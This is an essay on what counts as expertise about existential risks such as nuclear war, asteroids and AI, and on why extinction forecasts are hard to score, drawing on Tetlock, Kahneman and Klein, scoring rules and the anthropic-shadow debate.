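# Expertise on Existential Risk and How It Can Be Judged

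## What makes someone an expert, and what is missing when the event has never happened?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into academic use in 2002, and the hazards it covers include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Governments and private funders ask specialists how likely these events are and what would prevent them, and the answers often include numbers. In most fields, people are recognized as experts because they have a record of successes and failures that others can inspect. Nobody has such a record with human extinction, so it is unclear what kind of knowledge the specialists' answers are based on and how anyone else could check it.

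A mistake about the atomic bomb shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. In 1945, after the engineer Vannevar Bush explained to President Truman how the bomb worked, Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, told Truman, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." The U.S. Army (1957), in its history of the decision to use the bomb, quotes this from Truman's memoirs and adds that Leahy admitted the error in his own.

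Leahy had the credentials he claimed. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that he had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis and knew the navy's weapons well. The quotation site Quotewise has an unsourced passage in which Leahy attributes his mistake to "long experience with explosives" and mentions that he once headed the navy's Bureau of Ordnance. If the passage is genuine, Leahy explained his mistake well. His experience was with a different class of event, chemical explosions, which only rearrange the bonds between atoms. Fission splits the nucleus and releases millions of times more energy per kilogram. As Nielsen says, the bomb's design looks absurd to someone who doesn't know the new physics, because two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry, destroy a city when they come together fast enough.

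### Four things a person may know about a hazard

Someone who speaks about a hazard may know its mechanism, meaning how it does harm. They may know its effects, including how many people would die and what would happen to the survivors. They may know how probable it is, or what would prevent it. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, shows that a person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

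The Manhattan Project's physicists understood how the bomb worked better than anyone alive, but one of them later testified that in the early days they had spent little time thinking about its possible effects. In June 1945 four of the most distinguished, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, were asked whether a technical demonstration could end the war without an attack on a Japanese target. They replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. According to the U.S. Army history, Oppenheimer said afterwards, "We didn't know beans about the military situation," and they had no idea whether other means could make Japan surrender. The government had asked experts on fission to judge how the Japanese cabinet would behave.

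Expertise on existential risk has the same gaps. A virologist may know exactly how a pathogen spreads between mammals and have no special insight into the chance that somebody will release it. An engineer who trains AI systems knows a good deal about why they behave as they do, and perhaps nothing about how governments would respond to a dangerous one. Knowledge of prevention is hard to test, because nothing happens whether a safeguard worked or was never needed. Probability is the hardest of the four to connect with anything a specialist has practised, and it is also what the public most often asks for.

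### The conditions under which skill develops

For decades psychologists disagreed about whether experts were any good. Some studies found that experts made flawed decisions, while others found them superior to novices in almost every respect. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both findings were correct because the researchers had studied different jobs. Decision researchers had looked mostly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable. In his theory, competence has five components: knowledge of the domain, certain psychological traits, cognitive skills, sound decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. The first four belong to the person. The fifth, which earlier research had neglected, depends on the task, so even a talented person cannot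 supply it.

Shanteau argues that experts tend to perform well when they judge things rather than behaviour, and when what they judge is stable. It also helps if the problems recur and can be broken into parts and analysed objectively, if specialists agree on what they are looking at, and if they find out afterwards whether they were right. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts.

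In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein identified two conditions for developing expert intuition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had spent his studying the successes of fire commanders, but to their surprise they mostly agreed. The first condition is a regular environment, where events reliably follow signs that a person could in principle identify. The second is the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many burning buildings. The public has no such signs for predicting a share price, because the price would already reflect them. Poker meets both conditions despite its uncertainty, because better bets win more money over many hands.

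Three professions, nurses, physicians and auditors, appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. An auditor, for example, may be excellent on accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Leahy's case is close to their example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding of the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged, a situation their real skill doesn't cover. An expert's confidence doesn't show where the skill ends, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Kahneman and Klein do suggest that professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for error teach their members the limits of their competence. Leahy fits this suggestion poorly, because naval gunnery has both and he still went beyond his competence while citing his credentials.

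A weather forecaster meets the two conditions about as well as anyone. She says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and by tomorrow night she knows whether it rained. She does this hundreds of times a year. The weather keeps changing, which should count against her on Shanteau's list, but studies find that meteorologists' probabilities match the observed frequencies well. The repetition and feedback apparently compensate. Kahneman and Klein note that even weather forecasters do worse on hail than on routine temperature and precipitation. Someone who forecasts human extinction lacks nearly all of these advantages.

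| What skill needs | Rain tomorrow | Human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Thousands | None |
| Feedback | Within a day | After 2100, or never |
| Stable link between signs and outcomes | Known from physics and long records | Unknown; technology and politics keep changing |
| Agreement on which signs matter | High | Low |
| Division into parts that one can check | Yes, with numerical models | For some parts only |

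Statistical formulas, the usual remedy for weak human judgement, also fail here. In noisy environments, a simple formula often does better than a professional, mainly because it treats similar cases the same way. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons in which the formula did better in about half and the professional in only eight. But building a formula requires a body of similar cases, and there are none for human extinction.

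Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, which they understand as recognition: a sign in the situation calls up an answer from memory. But a person can also estimate an unprecedented risk by reasoning from theory, as the physicists of 1945 did when they correctly predicted an explosion that nobody had ever seen. This helps explain Leahy's error. Neither he nor the physicists had experience of atomic explosions, but the physicists had a theory whose parts they had measured in the laboratory, and they had had a working chain reaction in Chicago since December 1942. Even then they could not guarantee success, and officials treated a dud as a real possibility. So a person can have expertise on an event that has never happened if the processes that make it up have been observed. It is much less clear how far that holds for a war between nuclear powers, or for an AI system more capable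 than its makers, because those events depend partly on the decisions of people in situations that no one has been in.

### Doing the work and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory from interactional expertise in a 2002 article and in their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as building a detector or running a trial. Interactional expertise is knowing the field's language well enough to discuss the work with those who do it, without being able to do it oneself. People acquire it by spending a long time with practitioners. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and when he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, specialist judges could not reliably tell which answers were his.

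Anyone who manages or reviews research across several fields depends on interactional expertise. So does anyone who studies existential risk, which touches virology, computer science, military strategy and many other fields. But Collins learned to talk about physics from people who had detectors, and physicists whose claims depart too far from what the instruments show are eventually corrected. Human extinction has never happened, so no one has worked with it directly. People can contribute to virology or machine learning, but on the probability of extinction they can only become fluent in a debate, and the colleagues against whom their fluency might be measured have learned the same debate.

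That makes the choice of definition matter more than usual. Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experts must show superior performance that they can reproduce. They warn against identifying experts by reputation or style of reasoning, because an astrologer who reasons fluently from the charts would then qualify. Klein's school of research does rely on the judgement of peers, but those peers have real events to judge from, as when firefighters agree that a blaze would not have spread so far under a certain captain. Specialists on existential risk can nominate one another just as easily, but they have no existential catastrophe to judge from, so an outsider has to rely on indirect signs of expertise, such as those the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed.

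### How to score a probability

Once outcomes are known, a forecaster can be graded exactly. The grade is based on subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. This number need not be based on an observed frequency, so a person can give one for an event that has never happened. But a single outcome can almost never refute it. If someone gives an event a 6% chance and it happens, they may have been wrong or just unlucky.

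Calibration is the match, over many forecasts, between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of a hundred events, about thirty of them happen. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Researchers therefore use scoring rules, formulas that also reward a forecaster for giving higher probabilities of rain on wet days than on dry ones.

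The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both, and under either one forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q. Their expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p.

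Take two forecasters, one who says 1% and one who says 6%. These are the figures that superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and specialists respectively gave for human extinction by 2100 in a 2022 tournament, as the economist Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. On any question of this kind their scores would be:

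| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 6% | 0.0036 | 0.8836 | 0.062 | 2.813 |

If the event doesn't happen, a 1% forecast beats a 6% forecast by only 0.0035 on the Brier score, where lower is better. Separating the two forecasters takes many comparable questions, and human extinction provides only one. If 1% of the events in a set of questions occur, the average Brier scores are 0.0099 for the lower forecast and 0.0124 for the higher. If 6% occur, the higher forecast does better, with 0.0564 against 0.0589. Logarithmic scores convert directly into odds, and if the true rate is 1%, it takes about 90 questions, on average, for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the lower forecaster.

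The two rules treat rare events differently. If the first forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 1% and the event had then happened, the Brier score would have been worse by only 0.018, but the logarithmic score would have been worse by 2.3. A tournament that uses the Brier score therefore gives participants little reason to care whether a small risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, though the difference matters greatly for a policy on extinction. Leahy's "never", read as a probability of zero, gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, and an infinite logarithmic score.

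### How far ahead anyone has shown skill

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to apply this kind of scoring to politics, where experts make forecasts constantly but few people check them. He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected about 82,000 probability estimates from them over some two decades. Typically, they estimated the probabilities that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The average expert did little better than someone who gave each outcome the same probability, and did worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Specialists were hardly more accurate inside their own fields than outside them. About 15% of the events that the experts had called impossible or nearly so happened. The worst long-range forecasts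 came from people who explained everything by one big idea and were forecasting on their own subject, a finding that is relevant to existential risk because the field has several such ideas.

Kahneman and Klein attribute the failure of Tetlock's experts to the environment and conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would have gone very differently, and no one can say how. They also say that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers, which is a little harsh, because the experts did better than undergraduates who had read only short briefings. But specialists' knowledge beyond that of a well-informed generalist did not visibly improve their forecasts.

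Forecasters have done better on shorter-term questions. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast about 500 questions about world affairs, most of which closed within a year. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. After the first year it put the most accurate 2% into groups and called them superforecasters. As a group, they did not drift back towards the average in the following years, as they would have if they had merely been lucky. In *Superforecasting* (2015) Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. They also report that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier study had fallen towards chance by about five years out.

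Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris that the project showed ordinary people matching or beating experts in some domains, but did not examine the quality of their explanations. A policymaker therefore receives a probability from strangers without an explanation of how the harm would happen. Of the four kinds of knowledge, superforecasters have demonstrated skill with probability, over months and occasionally a year or two. Their record doesn't show whether they understand mechanisms or would know what to do about them.

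Specialist knowledge can apparently improve forecasts decades ahead on some subjects, which does not quite fit the verdict that long-range forecasting is impossible. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not on which national borders would change, although both are slow-moving matters in which the safest guess is usually that nothing will happen. Someone asked in 2022 about extinction by 2100 has to look 78 years ahead, about three times as far as the longest of those forecasts. Their estimate will probably also be small, and Karger concedes that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events.

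## Why does our survival so far not show who is right?

Humanity's survival so far is some evidence for the lowest estimates of extinction risk, but how much depends on how long people have lived with a hazard and on whether anyone would be left to notice if things had gone badly. It is considerable evidence about the risk from asteroids but almost none about the risk from AI.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

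The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability in three ways. She can point to how often similar events have happened, deduce the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. They hold that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

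Estimating an event's probability from past frequency requires a reference class, a set of past cases in which to count how often such events happened. An insurer estimating a driver's chance of crashing looks at other drivers in the same city, perhaps of the same age and with the same type of car. A different choice of data might change the answer by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the eurozone in 2015, something no country had ever done. One could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and these classes may give different frequencies. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that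 none of these shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

The objection is strong, though Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. It also applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Someone who calls extinction by AI nearly impossible has no more past cases to point to than someone who expects it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, but that is an argument about what governments may legitimately do, and it does not make a low estimate more likely to be right.

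They illustrate deduction from a theory with Sherlock Holmes, who in one story puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be exact because he has worked out that the man is searching six particular plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and the only uncertainty is which bust holds it. Nobody has such a theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming it would need as much as the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

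The essay argues that a forecaster who relies on judgement still needs cases or a theory, and is only spared from explaining herself. That seems slightly too harsh, because a long record of accurate forecasts on similar questions is a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain her method, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept such records for geopolitics. But it is hard to find a record that bears on extinction.

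### Why asteroids are different

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroid impact, because researchers can estimate its risk by combining past cases with theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and because frequency falls regularly with size, they can extend the curve to impacts larger than any observed. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists estimates of one impact in 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 km across and one in six million years for those at least 5 km across. Researchers can also use physics, data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions to calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky for a long period and ruin agriculture worldwide.

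Based on frequency alone, the chance that an asteroid of 1 km or more will strike Earth in a given century is about 1 in 5,000. Astronomers can improve on this estimate by tracking the asteroids. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that they have identified the paths of 95% of them, and cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. If all the known asteroids will miss, the unseen 5% carry a twentieth of the original risk, or 1 in 100,000, which is close to Ord's estimate.

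The effects of asteroid impacts are less certain than their frequency. Ord thinks an asteroid like the ten-kilometre one that struck at the end of the dinosaurs' era, 66 million years ago, would threaten humanity with extinction, while other scholars believe some people would survive. So even in the best case, we can know how often something happens without knowing how many people it would kill.

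A reader's comment under the essay points out another difference between asteroids and AI. An asteroid's approach does not depend on what people do, so one can estimate the risk if nobody responds, and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want that, so nobody can say what "the risk without precautions" would mean for AI. Two people who give different probabilities may therefore agree about the technology and disagree only about how careful everyone else will be.

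### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nuclear war lies between asteroids and AI because it has a record, but a short one with no events in it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, since August 1945. If the chance of an exchange were p every year, and each year were independent of the others, the chance of n quiet years in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often take the value of p that makes this chance 5% as an upper bound. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, that value is about 3/n, which is why the method is called the rule of three. For 81 years the bound is 3/81, or 3.7% a year. If the true chance were higher, a quiet period this long would have been less than 5% likely.

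Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a bound. After n trials with k events, it puts the chance of an event on the next trial at (k + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 1/83, or 1.2% a year. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every annual chance from 0 to 100% was equally likely, so it would have given even odds of a nuclear exchange in the first year. Another common starting assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half an event instead of a whole one, which halves the estimate to 0.5/82, or 0.6%, on the same evidence.

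| True chance per year | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3.7% | about 5% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The record is good evidence against a 10% chance of war each year, but it does little to distinguish 1% from 0.01%. A 1% chance means a war every century on average, and a 0.01% chance means one every ten thousand years, yet 81 years without a war favour the lower figure by only 2.2 to 1.

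The assumptions are also plainly false. Until 1949 only the United States had the bomb, so there could be no nuclear exchange. Leaving out those years raises the bound only to 3.9% and Laplace's estimate only to 1.3%. A bigger problem is that the danger has varied. The calculation counts 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, the same as an uneventful year in the 1990s, so it gives an upper limit only on the average danger since 1945. Whether next year will resemble that average depends on present leaders, weapons and alliances, which the count of quiet years doesn't measure.

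### One trial, and perhaps no one to score it

The 2022 tournament's forecasts of human extinction by 2100 were 6% and 1%, which put the probability of survival at 0.94 and 0.99. If people are still here in 2100, their survival would favour the lower extinction forecast by 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible would then put 51.3% on the lower one. If the danger is spread evenly over the 78 years, the four years since the tournament favour it by 1.003 to 1.

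Reaching 20 to 1 would take 58 independent trials without an event, since 1.053 to the 58th power is about 20. (The earlier figure of 90 questions is higher because it allows for an occasional event, which counts against the forecaster who gave the lower probability.) At 78 years per trial, 58 consecutive trials would take about 4,500 years.

Extinction would be stronger evidence than survival, favouring the higher forecast by 6 to 1, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Anyone who checks them will therefore find that humanity survived and that the lower forecaster did slightly better, whichever forecaster was closer to the truth.

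### Can a record on other rare events help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions, even one good enough to earn trust, cannot reveal whether she exaggerates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. The first may have the better overall record because she is slightly more accurate on everyday questions, yet still overestimate rare dangers by a factor of 10,000.

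Overall scores hide such errors. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions on events that happen half the time and 50 on events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who knows only these frequencies gets an average Brier score of 0.149. One who also predicts the rare events perfectly gets 0.125, a smaller gain than a modest improvement on the other 50 questions would bring.

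Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the size of the problem by comparing two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The exact forecaster always reports that probability, while the cautious one reports 1% whenever it is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the exact forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. They conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

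These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. The exact forecaster's advantage has a 95% chance of showing once each forecaster has answered roughly 1.645² × V/d² questions. Here d is the average advantage per question, and V is the variance of the difference between the two forecasters' scores, which measures the luck.

The forecasters differ only on the 1% of questions with true probabilities below 1%, so d is only about 0.000025 for the logarithmic score and 0.00000033 for the Brier score. If they answer different questions, V also includes the luck from all the other questions, and comes to 0.5 and 0.078 respectively. That gives 2.1 billion questions for the logarithmic score and 1.9 trillion for the Brier score. The essay's estimate of a trillion for the Brier score is the right order of magnitude, but its estimate of a hundred million for the logarithmic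 score is about twenty times too low because its derivation leaves out constant factors.

If both forecasters answer the same questions, as people do in a tournament, they get identical scores on 99 of every 100, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the difference between their scores. V falls to 0.000025 and 0.0000000033.

| Questions each must answer | Different questions | Same questions |
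|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 2.1 billion | 108,000 |
| Brier score | 1.9 trillion | 81,000 |

The figures for the same questions are rough because they depend on which few rare events happen to occur, but they are still far too high for any tournament that mixes ordinary and rare events. The IARPA tournament had about 500 questions, so 108,000 questions would take more than 200 tournaments of that size. But 99% of the questions in this calculation add no useful information, so someone who asked only about events with true probabilities below 1% would need about 1,100.

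The cautious forecaster in the thought experiment is also not very wrong. On half the questions where she differs from her rival, the true probability is above 0.5%, so she is off by less than a factor of two. The error that worries Narayanan and Kapoor is much larger and much easier to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million, her forecasts imply that about three will happen, but almost certainly none will. By the rule of three, 300 trials without an event are enough to count against a 1% rate. The error can therefore be detected if someone writes a few hundred suitable questions and scores them separately from the rest.

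*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reports a proof that no proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts, can distinguish forecasts by how they treat the extremes. The proof does not support the essay, because it concerns forecasts of quantities, such as millimetres of rain. For a yes-or-no question, a wrong probability always scores worse on average than the right one, but the difference may take many trials to show. Earthquake researchers constantly face this problem. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before the data arrive, whether the expected number of observations could tell two forecasts apart. Its simulations of events with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 use between 2,000 and 20,000 cells, each of which counts as a separate trial. Extinction by 2100 provides only one trial, which is too few to pass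 this check.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that scoring pushes forecasts upwards. Since a mistaken forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring, they advise anyone with a range of estimates to report the high end. They are more accurate in a footnote, where they give the mean of the range as the best forecast to report. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, the middle value is 0.1% but the mean is 0.37%. She should also use the mean to decide how much to spend on prevention, so it is misleading to call the higher figure inflated.

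The Brier score has the opposite weakness. *The problem with the Brier score* compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a true chance of 10%. On average they score 0.1 and 0.1125, so the forecaster who calls the event impossible gets the better (lower) score.

Even an excellent record on a thousand rare events would not answer the reference-class objection. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting whether a given volcano will erupt this month or a given head of state will die in office, and nobody would know whether that skill carries over to predicting whether an AI will escape control. Forecasting researchers largely accept this. When the statistician Nassim Taleb and his co-authors accused them of using sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, denied that their programme had ever tried to do this. Karger,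 Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, called forecasting tournaments "misaligned with the goal" of producing forecasts of existential risk that anyone could act on.

### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think that survival is even weaker evidence than these calculations suggest, because nobody could have observed anything else. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record makes deadly catastrophes look rarer than they are, because a planet where one killed everyone has nobody left to record it. The "shadow" in the title refers to these missing histories.

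Their simplest model assumes a chance P of 0.5 that a huge volcanic eruption occurs in a given period and a chance Q of 0.1 that humanity survives it. Out of 1,100 planets like Earth, 550 would have no eruption and 550 would have one, with people surviving on 55 of those. That leaves 605 inhabited planets, and on only 55 of these, or one in eleven, would people find an eruption in their past. The true chance is one in two, so the survivors' records understate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows as the event gets deadlier. For an event that nobody survives, the paper concludes that estimates based on history deserve no confidence.

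For example, Ćirković and colleagues plot the known impact craters by age and size, and large craters are missing from the recent past. Their absence is only weak evidence that large impacts are rare, because an asteroid 100 km across that struck within the last million years would have left nobody to find the crater.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors will find if P is already known to be 0.5. People on Earth instead know what they found and want to work out P. To do so, they must also count their long survival as evidence, because the inhabitants of dangerous planets seldom survive that long.

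Let Q be 0.1 again, and suppose that a planet's people have survived eleven periods with one eruption. The planet could be dangerous, with a one in two chance of an eruption per period, or safer, with the observed rate of one in eleven. People survive eleven periods 0.14% of the time on a dangerous planet and 39% of the time on a safer one, so survival alone favours the safer planet by about 281 to 1. But among planets whose people survive, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as common on the dangerous kind. Ćirković and colleagues rely on this second effect. Together, the two effects favour the safer planet by 72 to 1. Ignoring survival and treating eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses gives the same ratio, because the probability of seeing k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏQᵏ, and the factor Qᵏ is the same whatever P is.

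The intuition behind the shadow comes from cases like a fishing net with six-inch holes. The net catches only large fish, so the catch is no evidence of how many small fish the pond holds. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has those holes. If somebody who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, the holes are evidence that there are no small fish. In the same way, the fact that people exist after so long is evidence about how dangerous their planet is.

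He also imagines a Martian, Jill, who watches the Earth from safety. Her existence doesn't depend on Earth's volcanoes, so her data have no anthropic shadow, and she infers a low rate of eruptions from the quiet record. Jack, on Earth, knows everything she knows, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. It is hard to see how that difference could be evidence about volcanoes.

Philosophers may dispute the ordinary assumption Jill begins with, that if an event has a known chance P, one should believe to degree P that it will happen. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the fact that one exists, or is one particular person, should change one's beliefs about how many others there are. Some of their answers imply that Jill's assumption is wrong. Thomas admits that this is controversial, but replies that if it were a real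 obstacle, nobody could estimate the bias of a coin without first working out how the tosses might affect the future population. That seems a good reason to side with him, though it rests on how much we would have to give up if he were wrong.

Whether we count our survival as evidence can change published estimates. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the rate of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy every planet it reached. To avoid the anthropic shadow, they set aside our survival and used only the Earth's late formation, concluding that such events are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas counts the whole 13.7 billion years since the big bang as evidence and gets at least 4.5 billion years.

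The dispute matters little for nuclear war. Most exchanges would leave survivors who could report them, so few histories are missing from the record. Even if one exchange in ten killed everyone, the correction proposed by Ćirković and colleagues would raise the estimated rate by no more than about 11%. The dispute also matters little for AI, because powerful systems have existed for so short a time that we could learn almost nothing from their record even without an anthropic shadow. It matters most to people who study natural hazards, for which the record is very long.

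### The limit on natural extinction

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this record to put an upper limit on the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. If the rate of extinction is μ a year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). The reasoning is the same as for the 81 years without nuclear war, but the record is about 2,500 times as long. The rule of three would give a limit of about 1 in 67,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead calculate that a rate above 1 in 87,000 would make the record less than a tenth as likely as a negligible rate would, and a rate above 1 in 14,000 would make it less than a millionth as likely. Counting the two million years of the whole genus *Homo* lowers the first threshold to 1 in 870,000.

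The paper tests several models of the anthropic shadow. Perhaps a species needs a long time to develop science, so that only species with long histories can measure their extinction rate. When the necessary steps come by chance, this changes the upper limit on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, even if the typical wait is enormously long. Suppose science takes a million years on average and species usually die out after a thousand. The few that develop science will be those that did so unusually fast, and they will look back on about a thousand years. Humanity's history of 200,000 years therefore still counts against a high rate of extinction.

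The limit fails only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years, with almost no chance of developing sooner. The paper calls this implausible, partly because signs of modern behaviour, such as art and advanced tools, appear in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they become widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks the paper's correction is unnecessary because it treats the fact that humans lived long enough to become scientists as background rather than as part of the evidence. When he includes that fact as evidence, the original limits return exactly. Both sides of the argument about the shadow can therefore accept the limits. Other evidence is consistent with them. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and estimates for mammals run to at most 1.8 extinctions per million species-years.

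The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that it ignores how natural hazards might interact with the fragile systems modern people depend on. Early humans had no power grids to lose and no nuclear weapons, so nobody could mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge such cases. By their reasoning, anyone who thinks that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to believe that modern conditions have made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be.

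They conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they use a different kind of evidence for this. They take President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were "between one out of three and even", suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, and get an extinction risk for that year more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. The calculation is correct, but it relies on Kennedy's guess and an assumption, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor would call judgement.

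If the natural risk is at most 1 in 87,000 a year, it is at most about 0.09% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. A forecaster who says 1% and one who says 6% can both accept that. Their disagreement is almost entirely about hazards that people have created. Nuclear weapons have the longest record of any such hazard that could plausibly end humanity, and that record covers only the 81 years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

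## Were the nuclear strategists experts on nuclear war?

In the 1960s an Air Force general doubted the advice on nuclear war planning from Alain Enthoven, the civilian head of the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis. Enthoven told him, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." *Politically unthinkable?* (Michaels, 2024) takes the story from Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists and adds that Herman Kahn, another civilian, asked a military critic how many thermonuclear wars he had fought recently.

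The retort was partly fair. People usually trust officers over civilians on war because officers have experience of it, and neither man had experience of nuclear war. But this only removed the general's advantage, and Enthoven still had to give people a reason to prefer his own advice. He also discounted the general's experience too heavily. A general who has commanded bombers in a war knows that orders go astray, engines fail and frightened crews make mistakes, and presumably the same would happen in a nuclear war.

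Enthoven's reason was the way he studied nuclear war. He and Kahn had both worked at RAND, a research corporation that grew out of an Air Force project after the Second World War and hired economists, mathematicians and physicists to study a future war. Its researchers could not observe a nuclear war, so they calculated how many bombers would survive a surprise attack, wrote scenarios (imagined sequences of events leading into a war and through it), and ran games in which teams played the governments in a crisis. Training in economics or mathematics often helped more with this work than thirty years of military service, which gave nobody much advantage.

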